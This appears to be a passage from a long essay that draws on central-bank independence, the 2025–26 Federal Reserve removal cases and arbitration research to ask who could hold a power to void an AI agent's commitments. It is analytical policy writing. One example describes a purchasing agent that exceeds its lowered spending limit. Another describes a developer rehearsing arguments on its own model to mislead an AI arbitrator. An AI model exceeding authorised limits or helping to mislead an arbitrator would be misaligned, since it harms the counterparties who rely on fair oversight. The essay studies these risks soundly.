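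Adam Posen objected that a third factor might produce both the independence and the low inflation. He thought a central bank could keep fighting inflation only if some powerful group supported it, and that this group was mainly the financial sector. He built a measure of how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation, using features such as whether banks could also deal in securities and whether the country had a federal government. Once he included it, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. In a broader version of the objection, the third factor is the public's attitude to inflation. In 1998 Bernd Hayo reported that, in European surveys, people in low-inflation countries gave more priority to fighting rising prices.

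Posen also tested credibility more directly in 1998. If people believe an independent bank when it promises lower inflation, they should moderate their wage demands quickly, and inflation should fall with less unemployment. He found that reducing inflation did no less economic damage in industrial countries with independent central banks, and if anything did more. That is a serious problem for the claim that independence makes promises believable. One possible reply is that wage contracts last for years and people respond slowly even to promises they believe.

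Evidence from financial markets looks better for independence. In May 1997, the UK government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Mark Spiegel estimated in 1998 that investors' long-run inflation expectations, judging by government bond prices, fell by about half a percentage point when this happened. Voters' and banks' attitudes to inflation can't have changed that week, so they don't explain the fall. But investors may also have taken the announcement as news about the new government's intentions.

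Philip Keefer and David Stasavage's answer, which concerns who can undo the delegation, seems to me the most useful. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) makes a similar point about Germany.

Keefer and Stasavage (2003) compared countries between 1975 and 1994. They found that legal independence for the central bank was associated with lower inflation mainly where several political actors, such as a president and a legislature controlled by another party, had to agree before the law could change. Legal independence added little where one person could rewrite the law. Governments with such checks also replaced central bank governors for political reasons less often. The effect was larger when the political actors disagreed strongly with each other.

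Later tests with better data have not settled the matter. In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 earlier studies and found an effect of independence even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. In a separate analysis of more than 100 countries published that year, they found no general relationship. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez reported in 2020 that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, especially in the more democratic ones. That fits Keefer and Stasavage's finding fairly well.

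Governments don't seem to adopt independence where they need it most. Cukierman predicted in 1994 that central banks would be more independent in countries with a stronger temptation to inflate, more political instability and more public debt. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts report that a test using legal indices rejected all three predictions, though they point out that the indices describe the laws countries have, not those that would suit them best. Similarly, the developers with the strongest temptation to cancel promises may not appoint the most independent holders.

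### Powers of instruction that nobody has used

Several countries with independent central banks let the government overrule them if it does so openly. Australia's procedure dates from 1959. If the government and the Reserve Bank can't agree, the Treasurer can have the Governor-General issue an order that sets the policy. The government takes responsibility for the policy, and the Treasurer must give parliament the order, the government's reasons and the bank's statement of its case within 15 sitting days.

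Canada adopted its version in 1967, six years after the government tried to remove the governor, James Coyne, with a bill declaring his job vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne resigned the next day. The finance minister can now give the Bank of Canada a written directive, but it must be specific, cover a stated period and be published. Canadians generally expect that a governor who received one would resign.

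The UK Treasury can instruct the Bank of England in an emergency, but only through an order that lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. New Zealand's 1989 law let the government replace its central bank's objective for up to a year through a published order, and the 2021 act that succeeded it appears to keep this power.

No government has used any of these four powers. In 2023 an official review recommended that Australia's parliament repeal the Treasurer's power, and the government at first agreed. Two former treasurers were among those who objected, and parliament kept the power in the reforms it passed in 2024. That September, before the reforms passed, the Greens demanded that the Treasurer use the power to cut interest rates, and he refused.

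A government's unused power to overrule a central bank is weak evidence that the bank is independent, and the same applies to a holder that a developer has never overruled. A 1946 law let the UK Treasury give the Bank of England directions. The Treasury never formally did so before 1997, but the government had the final say on interest rates throughout those years. It didn't need to issue a direction because the Bank did what the government wanted. Rules that make overruling public protect a holder only if the government can't get its way in private.

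### Why visible interference is costly

Lohmann asks why a government that can abolish an independent central bank so often leaves it alone. She writes that the political penalty for overriding the bank is in effect infinite in Rogoff's model and zero in Posen's account. She thinks it lies in between and depends on who is watching. Voters, unions, investors and other governments can each punish interference, and she calls this punishment an audience cost.

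Creating an institution matters because it gives all these people the same event to watch for. A politician who breaks a promise about inflation can claim that journalists misquoted him, but firing a central banker for refusing to cut rates is widely reported and can't plausibly be called a misunderstanding. This supports Al-Nowaihi and Levine's reply to the objection that delegation only relocates the problem.

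Voters can throw out a government, but they follow monetary policy too loosely to tell a justified exception from a bad one. Bankers, union negotiators and economists can tell the difference, but they are too few to decide an election. From 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a yearly target for money supply growth. It regularly missed the target and explained why to these specialists, and its reputation did not suffer.

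Germany's regional governments also watched the Bundesbank, but with a narrower interest. They appointed most of its council and controlled the parliamentary chamber that had to agree to any change in the law protecting its independence. Lohmann says they paid little attention to inflation but a great deal to any threat to their right to appoint. They could delay a reform and make it difficult for the central government, although it still got most of what it wanted in 1957 and 1992. She thinks the Bundesbank worked well because different people watched different parts of it.

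She also wants institutions to have a part that breaks first under stress and is easy to repair, which German engineers call a *Sollbruchstelle*. The gold standard lacked one, so countries that had to leave it suffered badly. In an AI arrangement, this part might be a rule that suspends a promise for three days while the holder decides whether to void it, so that a dispute doesn't force the developer to either obey the holder or dismiss it.

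One weakness of the theory is that it fits almost any outcome. It can explain punishment of a government by a high audience cost, and a lack of punishment by the audience excusing the exception. Lohmann even suggests that the International Monetary Fund's poor record of getting borrowers to keep their promises could be a sign of healthy flexibility, although she gives more weight to the Fund's lack of an audience able to punish anyone. To predict an outcome with the theory, one has to say beforehand who will be watching and what they will do.

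### The attempts to remove Federal Reserve officials

The United States has no procedure for openly instructing its central bank, so a president who wants lower interest rates has to persuade or replace the people who set them. President Trump attacked the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, throughout the spring of 2025 for not cutting rates. On 21 April US shares fell by more than 2% and the dollar reached a three-year low. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Tariffs were also worrying investors that month, but this looks very much like an audience cost.

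In May the Supreme Court let Trump keep two dismissed members of federal labour boards out of office while they sued. Its order called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Zawya's *US Supreme Court says Fed is unique* quotes an analyst who "breathed a sigh of relief" on reading the order.

On 25 August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. No president had tried to remove a governor in the bank's 112 years. The head of the federal housing agency had accused Cook of mortgage fraud because in 2021, before she joined the board, she described homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her primary residence. Cook denies fraud and says Trump moved to remove her because she refused to cut rates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026), her lawyer called the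 Georgia description an "isolated notation" and said that an earlier application to the same lender had listed that property as a vacation home.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in Cook's favour on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The president had argued that no court could review his view of what counts as "cause". The majority disagreed, and held that he must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It found his definition of cause too lenient and Cook's too strict. It called the threshold "substantial" and said that it depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The majority did not decide whether Cook's conduct met that threshold.

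On the same day, in a case about Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, the Court held that presidents can dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) notes that the ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. The majority in Cook's case relied on the Fed's resemblance to the first national banks of the 1790s and 1810s. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. A dozen agencies had seemed to have equally solid legal protection, but now only the Fed's is certain.

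For an AI arrangement, who holds the office between dismissal and judgment may matter more than the final ruling. Lower courts let Cook stay in office while she sued, and the Supreme Court agreed that they could, because making her wait outside would "significantly interfere" with the bank's independence. Slaughter also sued, but the Court let the president keep her out in the meantime. Both cases took many months, and the delay protected Cook but hurt Slaughter only because of who held the office during it. If a developer dismisses a holder in June and the engineering firm's processors are due in July, the interim rule decides whether that holder can still act before they arrive.

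The attempt to remove Cook continued after the ruling. A footnote said that nothing prevented the president from "trying again" with proper notice, and in August the White House gave her until the 26th to respond to much the same allegations. In October Trump set up a committee to hear the case in private and recommend whether there was cause to remove her. The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook* lists its members as his economic adviser Kevin Hassett and two other administration officials, Andrea Lucas and Keith Sonderling. Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyers called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The hearing, first planned for early November, is now due on 14 December, and Cook has said she won't attend unless the terms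 change. In early December 2026 she was still a governor, more than 15 months after Trump first tried to remove her.

A right to a hearing protects an official much less when the accuser chooses the panel. Cook's real protection is that a court can review the result. A developer's agreement with a holder could have the same flaw if it required "cause" for dismissal but let the developer decide whether cause existed.

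### What markets and interest rates showed

If investors expect a government to take over its central bank, short-term interest rates should fall because investors expect rate cuts, and long-term rates should rise because they expect more inflation later. That happened briefly on 16 July 2025, when news outlets reported that Trump was about to fire Powell. Long-term bond yields rose and the dollar fell, but both moves partly reversed within about an hour, after Trump called a dismissal unlikely. The August announcement about Cook produced the same pattern, but the changes were only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

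Investors may have stayed calm because they thought one governor's vote mattered little, or because they expected the courts to stop the president. If they were counting on the courts, their small reaction is evidence of trust in judges more than in the central bank. It also meant that the attempt did the president less harm, which suggests that people who rely on one safeguard may not punish an attack on another.

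The Federal Reserve's conduct is better evidence of actual independence. Trump chose Kevin Warsh to replace Powell as chair in May 2026, and Powell stayed on the board as a governor despite a threat to fire him. In September the bank raised interest rates. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that Trump said Warsh should have voted against the rise, and that the bank was expected to raise rates again in December. But inflation was well above the 2% target, so even a fairly compliant board might have found it hard not to raise rates.

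The same article describes pressure that an audience can't see. Warsh and Trump have spoken several times since May, but the calls Trump has mentioned don't appear in the Federal Reserve's published calendars. Powell disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. Nobody has shown that the calls with Warsh changed a decision, but private contact has mattered before. Thomas Drechsel estimated the effect of political pressure from records of meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and from President Nixon's campaign for lower rates before the 1972 election. He found that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raised prices by about 7% and brought no lasting gain in output.

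### What carries over to an AI override

Some of this applies directly to a third party that can void an AI agent's commitments. The developer can publish the holder's terms, agree that a dismissed holder stays in place until someone else has reviewed the dismissal, and log every contact with the holder. It can also give someone with a different interest a veto over changes, as Germany's regional governments had. Keefer and Stasavage's results suggest that this veto would do more to make the holder's independence believable than any wording in the mandate.

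A central bank's performance is much easier to judge than a holder's. Statistical offices publish inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with the 2% target. There is no such number for a holder, because a high rate of voiding might mean that the holder favours the developer or that the agent makes a lot of mistakes. A central bank also sets one interest rate for everybody, so it can't quietly do a favour for one borrower. A holder rules on each promise separately, so it could treat 99 counterparties fairly and cheat the one with the most valuable deal.

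A new holder also has no record, but it could build one faster than a central bank, which makes only about eight interest rate decisions a year. The firm with £80,000 at risk can tolerate a holder that gives way in up to 21% of the cases where the developer would profit from voiding. A holder that gave way that often would have less than a 5% chance of refusing 13 such requests in a row, so 13 straight refusals are fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. The firm with £90,000 at risk, whose limit is about 7%, would need 41 straight refusals. An agent that makes thousands of deals could generate that many requests within weeks. But outsiders would have to know which requests were improper, and a holder could refuse small requests to earn trust, which would make it worthwhile for someone to pay for one large favour.

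The audience for a central bank's independence is the hardest thing for a developer to reproduce. Millions of people learn within hours that a president has tried to fire a central banker, but a change of arbitrator at a software company would probably not make the news. Suppose a developer has 500 clients, each worth £1,000 a year in profit, and could gain £50,000 by dismissing the holder of the voiding power. The dismissal loses money only if more than 50 clients leave for a year. If all 500 hear about it, more than one in ten must leave, but if only 100 hear about it, more than half of them must.

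AI agents on the other side of these deals might be a better audience than people in one respect. Lohmann describes a large audience of poorly informed voters and a small one of informed specialists. If thousands of firms used AI purchasing agents, the audience could be both large and well informed. Each agent could check a public register before every deal, read the reasons for a dismissal, and demand a better price or refuse to trade if the reasons were weak. However, many of the agents might run on the same few models, and those that did could all make the same mistake about a dismissal at once. Some might run on a model built by the developer they were supposed to be watching.

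## How can an arbitrator be independent of the parties who appoint and pay it?

Arbitrators have much less protection than central bankers. They have no fixed term, hardly anyone watches their work, and they earn nothing unless somebody appoints them. Companies still trust them with very large disputes, so arbitrators are obvious candidates for the power to void an AI agent's commitments.

### From appointment to award

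Arbitration is private judging that both sides agree to in advance. Suppose the contract between the developer and the engineering firm has an arbitration clause, and the developer claims that its agent sold the same processors twice. The developer sends the firm a notice of arbitration, and the two sides set up a tribunal. The tribunal may be a single arbitrator whom both accept. If it has three, each side typically appoints one and an independent authority appoints the chair, as *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* explains. The tribunal reads the arguments and evidence, holds a hearing if it needs one, and issues a binding decision called an award. If the loser ignores the award, the winner can ask a court to enforce it. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies,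 such as an unfair procedure.

Arbitration suits a third party who can void a deal only on fixed triggers. If the trigger is that the agent sold the processors twice, the arbitrator only has to find out whether it did. But if a clause lets the arbitrator void the deal whenever that seems best, the arbitrator would be changing the parties' rights instead of establishing what they already were. English law lets a tribunal decide by fairness instead of strict law, but only if the parties agree. A court might also treat someone with open discretion to end a contract as a kind of manager instead of an arbitrator. Their decision would then not count as an award, so it couldn't be enforced under the New York Convention.

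Arbitrators also can't start a case themselves. If the firm is planning a cyberattack and the developer hasn't noticed or doesn't care, nobody will file a claim and the commitment will stand, however well the parties drafted the trigger. To cover such cases, the contract would have to let an outsider, such as a regulator or the intended victim, ask for a ruling.

### No ties and no leaning

An arbitrator is independent if she has no ties to a party, such as shares, a job or a stream of fees, and impartial if she doesn't favour either side. An arbitrator who owns shares in the developer isn't independent, though she may still decide fairly. One who has never dealt with the developer but thinks customers usually invent their complaints is independent without being impartial. Disclosure rules concentrate on ties because they are much easier to check than biases.

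Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration laws, a party can challenge an arbitrator if circumstances raise "justifiable doubts" about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence. The party doesn't have to prove actual bias, which would usually be impossible.

The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest, revised in 2024, sort common situations into coloured lists. Under the strictest part of the red list, someone with a significant financial interest in one of the parties may not serve even if everybody consents. The orange list covers ties that an arbitrator should disclose, including two or more appointments by the same party within three years. A party that doesn't object within 30 days of the disclosure generally loses the right to do so. The green list covers ties too slight to need disclosure. The guidelines aren't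 law, but courts and arbitral institutions often consult them.

In *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered how much repeated appointments matter. Halliburton had provided cementing services on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010. It settled the claims against it and asked its insurer, Chubb, to pay. Chubb refused, arguing that the settlement was unreasonable. Each company picked an arbitrator, but they couldn't agree on a chair, so the High Court appointed one of Chubb's candidates, Mr Rokison. According to Hill Dickinson's *Revisiting Halliburton -v- Chubb*, he had already told Halliburton and the court about earlier arbitrations involving Chubb, including some in which a party had appointed him. He then accepted two more cases about the same disaster without telling Halliburton. Chubb appointed him in one of these,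 a similar claim by the rig's owner.

The court asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. All five judges held that Rokison had breached a legal duty to disclose the new case involving Chubb. But they refused to remove him, because the law had been unclear at the time, he had received no secret payment, and he had offered to consider resigning from the later cases if they turned out to overlap with Halliburton's. An arbitrator can breach the duty and still keep the job because the judges assessed the duty as things stood when he took the new case, but assessed the possibility of bias on what people knew by the removal hearing.

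The *Arbitration Act 2025*, which took effect that August in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, wrote arbitrators' duty to disclose into statute. Under the Halliburton ruling, they had to disclose only what they knew, according to 4 Pump Court's *Halliburton v Chubb in the Supreme Court*. They must now also disclose what they ought reasonably to know. The duty begins when someone approaches them about an appointment, and the parties can't agree to waive it.

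The Act concerns only doubts about impartiality, because English arbitration law has no separate requirement of independence. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), which administers cases under its own rules, requires arbitrators to keep disclosing anything that might cast justifiable doubt on their impartiality or independence (LCIA, *The English Arbitration Act 2025*, 2025). An override agreement should follow the LCIA's rule, because a counterparty can check an override holder's income but not its state of mind.

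### Removing an arbitrator or an award

Under the Model Law's default procedure, a party has 15 days to challenge an arbitrator after learning of the grounds for the challenge. The tribunal decides first, and if it rejects the challenge, the party has 30 days to go to court. The arbitration can continue in the meantime. English law lets a party ask the court directly to remove an arbitrator. Under the *Arbitration Act 2025*, a court can't make an arbitrator pay the costs of a removal case unless the arbitrator acted in bad faith. This protection matters for a holder of the power to void an AI agent's commitments, because a rich developer could otherwise intimidate the holder with the threat of legal costs.

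The loser can ask a court to set the award aside, within three months under the Model Law and normally within 28 days in England. The usual grounds are that the tribunal had no authority over the dispute or that something went seriously wrong with the procedure. English courts may also hear appeals on points of law, unless the parties have excluded them, but they won't correct mistakes of fact. If an honest arbitrator wrongly finds that the agent sold the processors twice, the engineering firm will normally have to accept the finding. The choice of arbitrator therefore matters more than the choice of trial judge, whose errors a higher court can more easily correct.

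### What happens when one side appoints

Lawyers have long suspected that arbitrators favour whoever appointed them. It is hard to tell from past awards whether they do, because parties look for arbitrators who already agree with them. If the developer appoints someone who has always read contracts strictly, and she reads this one strictly too, the appointment may not have affected her decision.

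Puig and Strezhnev (2017) avoided this problem with an experiment in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*. They told some professional arbitrators, chosen at random, that a party had appointed them, and told others that the appointment was blind, meaning that they wouldn't know who had chosen them (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, 2016). More than 250 arbitrators responded to hypothetical scenarios (Simson, *Party-Appointed Arbitrators Favor Their Appointers*, 2016). Those who were told that a party had appointed them tended to favour that party. Their existing opinions can't explain this, because the versions were assigned at random. Money can't explain it either, because the imaginary appointer wasn't paying them.

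The experiment isolates the effect of appointment but leaves out much of a real case, including colleagues on the tribunal and a reputation to protect. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (Harvard International Law Journal, 2023) calls most of the empirical claims about party appointees "deeply flawed". It defends party appointment by arguing that an arbitrator who takes one side's case seriously can protect a tribunal from groupthink. That might be true of a tribunal of three, but it doesn't help when a single arbitrator decides.

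One remedy is to let the parties choose the arbitrator without telling the arbitrator who chose them. CPR, an American dispute resolution organisation, has rules for this, although Davis, a lawyer at the firm Aceris, knew of no reported cases when he described them. Blinding removes the loyalty that Puig and Strezhnev measured. But the developer can still pick someone who already favours its side, and an arbitrator who wants more work can guess which side is likely to need an arbitrator again.

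### The customer who comes back

Employment disputes resemble AI deals more closely, because a large employer may go to arbitration dozens of times and an employee usually goes once. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled from 2003 to 2007 under employer-written procedures. Arbitrators made an award in 1,213 cases, and employees won some money in 21.4% of those.

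Employees won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared only once in the data, but 16.9% against employers that appeared more often. Large employers might do better for reasons other than arbitrator bias. They can afford good lawyers, they may treat staff more fairly, and their internal grievance procedures may settle the strongest claims before arbitration.

These explanations don't account for employees winning less often when the same arbitrator handles more than one of an employer's cases. Among the employers that appeared repeatedly, employees won 18.6% of cases when the arbitrator had no other case with that employer in the data, and 12.0% when the arbitrator did. In a statistical model that also allowed for repeat employers' general advantage, employees' odds of winning were about 40% lower when the employer and arbitrator were paired more than once. Colvin and Gough (2015) found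 a similar effect in 2,802 awards over 11 years.

Colvin offers two explanations for the pairing effect. Arbitrators may favour an employer in the hope of getting more of its cases, or employers may learn which arbitrators already favour them and keep choosing those. The result for an employee is much the same either way. His data didn't show where each case took place or what kind of claim it was, so he can't rule out an explanation that doesn't involve bias. If some regions have few arbitrators and many weak claims, employees would lose more often in repeated pairings even if the arbitrators were unbiased. But Colvin thinks the effect may be larger than his figures suggest, because experienced lawyers for employees sometimes agree with an employer to keep using an arbitrator both sides trust, and those fairer pairings raise employees' average results.

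The employer paid all the arbitrator's fees in 97% of the cases. The Association requires this so that employees can afford to bring claims, but the requirement also makes the employer the only paying customer. Requiring the developer to pay for every override case would have the same disadvantage.

### How a biased choice changes the whole panel

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) has better data for separating these explanations. It covers roughly 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, sends both sides a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side can strike some of the names. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to get the case than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, leaning towards the industry wouldn't improve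 an arbitrator's chance of selection, because each side would strike those who favoured the other. For some cases, Egan and colleagues could see the whole list and compare arbitrators available for the same dispute, which largely rules out the objection that industry-friendly arbitrators simply attract different cases.

The table shows how this could affect the engineering firm, which refuses the deal if its chance of losing the processors is above 20%. Suppose a panel has five arbitrators who would give way to the developer in 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% of the cases where it would profit from voiding. The developer strikes first and knows all five records. If the firm knows nothing, it strikes at random from the rest, and a lottery decides if more than one name is left. (The figures are invented, and as before there is a 5% chance of a real emergency and a 70% chance of a profitable case.)

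| How they choose | Average rate of giving way | Chance of voiding | Firm's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two strikes each, both informed | 15% | 15.5% | £4,500 |
| Random assignment | 20% | 19% | £1,000 |
| One strike each, only the developer informed | 23.8% | 21.6% | −£1,600 |
| Two strikes each, only the developer informed | 28.3% | 24.8% | −£4,800 |

An informed firm does best when both sides can strike arbitrators' names, but an uninformed firm does better with no say at all, and a second strike leaves it worse off. Egan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a proposal to give investors more strikes.

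The arbitrators are also likely to change their behaviour. When only the developer is informed, the arbitrator who would give way in 5% of cases never gets work. If each side has two strikes, the one who would give way in 10% doesn't either. Both arbitrators therefore have a reason to become more lenient. In the model of Egan and colleagues, arbitrators with perfectly fair views gradually come to favour the industry because only the firms can punish them. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would increase the average investor's award by $60,000. About 60% of this comes from firms being better at striking names, and 40% from this shift across the whole pool, which affects even well-informed investors.

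Higher pay makes the drift worse because it makes each appointment more valuable to the arbitrator. Doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by an estimated $45,000. A developer that offers unusually high fees to attract good arbitrators could therefore end up with a more compliant panel.

### An institution that lived off one industry

Letting an institution choose the arbitrator reduces the parties' influence over the individual, but the institution also needs customers. The National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company, handled 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006. Credit card companies and debt collectors named it in their contracts, and card holders had little choice but to accept. A Harvard law professor who arbitrated for the Forum said it had removed her from a card company's remaining cases after she ruled for a customer.

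In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the Forum. She alleged that it had presented itself as neutral while hiding its financial links, through a group of investment funds, to a major debt collection business. Within days the Forum agreed to stop taking new consumer cases, without admitting wrongdoing.

The consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2007 that the Forum's arbitrators ruled for businesses in 94% of their California cases. By itself, this is weak evidence of bias, since debt collectors also win most cases in court, often because the debtor never responds. The hidden ownership is more troubling, because no disclosure by an individual arbitrator would have revealed it. Anyone appointing an arbitral institution to hold override power should ask who owns it and how much of its revenue comes from the developer, and should also name a successor. Many contracts named only the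 Forum, and after it withdrew, courts disagreed about whether another arbitrator could take over.

### Remedies when the developer is the regular

A developer's position in AI deals would be even stronger than a large employer's. If its agent makes a thousand deals a day, it might send an arbitrator two disputes in one morning, while the engineering firm might never have another. The International Bar Association's orange list requires arbitrators to disclose two appointments by the same party within three years. The firm would learn nothing from a statement that the arbitrator has "previous appointments", because that would be true in every case. It would learn more from the share of the arbitrator's income that comes from the developer. If an arbitrator earns £200,000 a year and £2,000 a case, for example, a 5% limit on that share would allow five of the developer's cases a year.

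Overlapping cases are also more likely, because one fault in the agent can lead to a hundred disputes. The developer then learns from the first few which arguments persuade a particular arbitrator, while each customer sees only its own case. But RPC's *Halliburton v Chubb*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the court saw "sound reasons" for repeat appointments in the specialist insurance disputes it was considering, and an arbitrator who already understands the fault is quicker and more consistent. To keep this benefit without the information advantage, the developer could give every customer the arguments and evidence from the earlier cases, with names removed.

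Random assignment seems the best single remedy, because it removes the developer's choice of arbitrator and most of the arbitrators' reason to compete for its approval. The parties must be able to verify that the draw was fair. FINRA had the accountants Ernst & Young check the process that produces its lists, but two software agents could run a verifiable draw themselves. Each agent picks a secret number and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which prevents the sender from changing the number later but doesn't reveal it. They then reveal the numbers, add them up and divide by the size of the panel, and the remainder selects the arbitrator. The draw is fair if at least one agent chose its number at random. An agent that sees it will get a strict arbitrator might refuse to reveal its number, so refusal should carry a penalty, such as losing the case.

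Random assignment doesn't help if everyone on the panel depends on the developer. Pooling fees reduces this dependence. Each developer could pay a small levy on every deal, disputed or not, and the panel could pay its arbitrators a flat salary. Egan and colleagues suggest something similar for securities cases. But if one developer contributes 80% of the levy, the panel still depends on that developer, which can threaten to leave. The National Arbitration Forum had the same problem. Pooling therefore works best when several developers share a panel and none is essential to it.

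Publishing decisions makes bias easier to detect. Colvin's study was possible only because California required arbitration providers to publish the names of employers and arbitrators along with the results. If a panel assigns cases at random, differences in the cases are unlikely to explain large differences between its arbitrators' decisions. Suppose the panel as a whole voids 15% of disputed promises and one arbitrator voids 25%. After that arbitrator has decided 50 cases, the gap is about two standard errors. That justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bias, because on a large panel at least one arbitrator is likely to reach it by chance.

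Publication also makes the choice of arbitrator fairer if the parties can still strike names. Brokerage firms are said to keep private rankings of arbitrators, and Egan and colleagues found that firms had less of an advantage when the investor hired a specialist lawyer. An AI agent working for the engineering firm could read every published ruling in minutes. Alternatively, customers could act through a trade association or a shared insurer that appears as often as the developer does, much as unions do in labour arbitration. Lady Arden, one of the judges in Halliburton's case, suggested that an arbitrator can usually disclose another appointment without breaching confidentiality by naming only the party common to both cases.

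### Disputes at human speed

The cases in Colvin's study that ended in an award took an average of 361.5 days, but the engineering firm needs its processors in July. Faster procedures exist. Many institutions can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two, and the *Arbitration Act 2025* lets courts enforce that arbitrator's orders. The Act also lets tribunals quickly dismiss claims that have no real prospect of success. But even an emergency ruling commonly takes a week or two.

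Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government. For high-value commitments, they recommend naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, so that people can contest or unwind a deal that one agent obtained by deception. They add that this works "only at human speed". Their advice assumes that the organisations involved have accepted common rules, as sellers on a marketplace do. On the open internet, no one has the authority to impose an arbitrator on agents that have never met.

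In one example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest having the agent seek confirmation before it commits, and adding a cooling-off period so that someone can intervene.

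A cancellation period makes the counterparty wait. If the developer can cancel for any reason within 48 hours, it holds the override during that time, and the engineering firm shouldn't spend anything until the period ends. Losing two days in June hardly matters for a promise about July's processors, but it would ruin a deal in which the firm's agent wants to resell the capacity ten seconds later.

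The number of disputes is a problem too. If 5% of a thousand daily deals lead to a dispute and each takes two hours, the panel needs about 13 people working full time. If each case costs £2,000, disputes add an average of £100 to the cost of every deal. That is small for a £100,000 sale but would make a £50 sale pointless.

### Arbitrators that are AI systems

AI arbitrators could remove most of this delay and cost. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced one for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision. Because a human reviews every draft, the process still runs at human speed, though it is probably much faster than ordinary arbitration. It also settles disputes between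 people, not AI agents.

The company that operates an AI arbitrator may want it to be appointed again, even though the AI itself has no career to protect and doesn't hope for another appointment. If developers choose among competing AI arbitrators, the operators have the same reason to please developers as the human arbitrators in Egan and colleagues' model, and they can adjust their software more easily than a person can change her views.

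The conflict is most serious when the arbitrator runs on the developer's own model. By the International Bar Association's standards, this looks worse than an arbitrator owning shares in a party, since the developer built the arbitrator and may be able to change it. By updating the model between June and July, the developer could in effect replace the arbitrator after the firm has spent its £80,000. The model may also favour the developer without anyone intending it. Suppose the agent promised capacity "for July", meaning by 31 July, but the firm understood it as from 1 July. An arbitrator built on the same model may find the agent's reading the natural one. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models judging text tended to prefer their own writing even when human readers rated the alternatives equally good.

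The developer could also rehearse by privately testing twenty versions of an argument on a copy of its own model before the hearing, which it couldn't do with a human arbitrator. If each version has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong ruling in the developer's favour, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work.

Giving the arbitral institution a frozen copy of the model prevents secret updates, but it also makes it easier for the developer to rehearse its arguments, because it knows exactly which model it will face. Using a rival company's model makes rehearsal harder, but the rival might gain if the developer's customers lose confidence in it. It would probably be better for the institution to hold frozen models from several companies and draw one at random after both sides have submitted their arguments. The developer would then need an argument that misleads most of the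 models.

Human review is still useful, but someone who approves 50 draft rulings a day will probably start to trust them. Reviewers could instead decide a random tenth of the cases without seeing the drafts, which would be five cases a day, or about ten hours' work. The institution could then suspend a model whose rulings differ too often from the reviewers'.

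## Should an escrow agent, a trustee or a board hold the power?

An arbitrator acts only when somebody brings a claim, and its role ends with the award. A developer might instead want someone to hold the override from the day its agent makes a promise until the day the promise falls due. An escrow agent keeps money or documents for two parties and hands them over when conditions both have agreed to are met. A trustee holds property or rights for the benefit of named people. A board, such as a company's independent directors or a "security council" that can change a blockchain system's code, decides by vote. The table gives the usual terms for each, though a contract can alter most of them.

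| | Escrow agent | Trustee | Board or council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owes duties to | Both parties, but only to follow their instructions | The named beneficiaries | Its own company or community, unless its mandate names someone else |
| Judgement allowed | Almost none | Little before a default, much more after it | Usually wide |
| Who can replace it | Both parties together | The beneficiaries or a court | Often whoever appointed it |
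| What it is told | The documents listed in its instructions | Regular certificates from the borrower | Mostly what management shares |
| Speed | Hours if nobody objects, months if somebody does | Days to months | Hours for a council on call, weeks for most boards |
| Price of a wrong decision | Damages for departing from its instructions | Damages for negligence | Usually a lost seat or reputation |

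### Escrow agents and factual triggers

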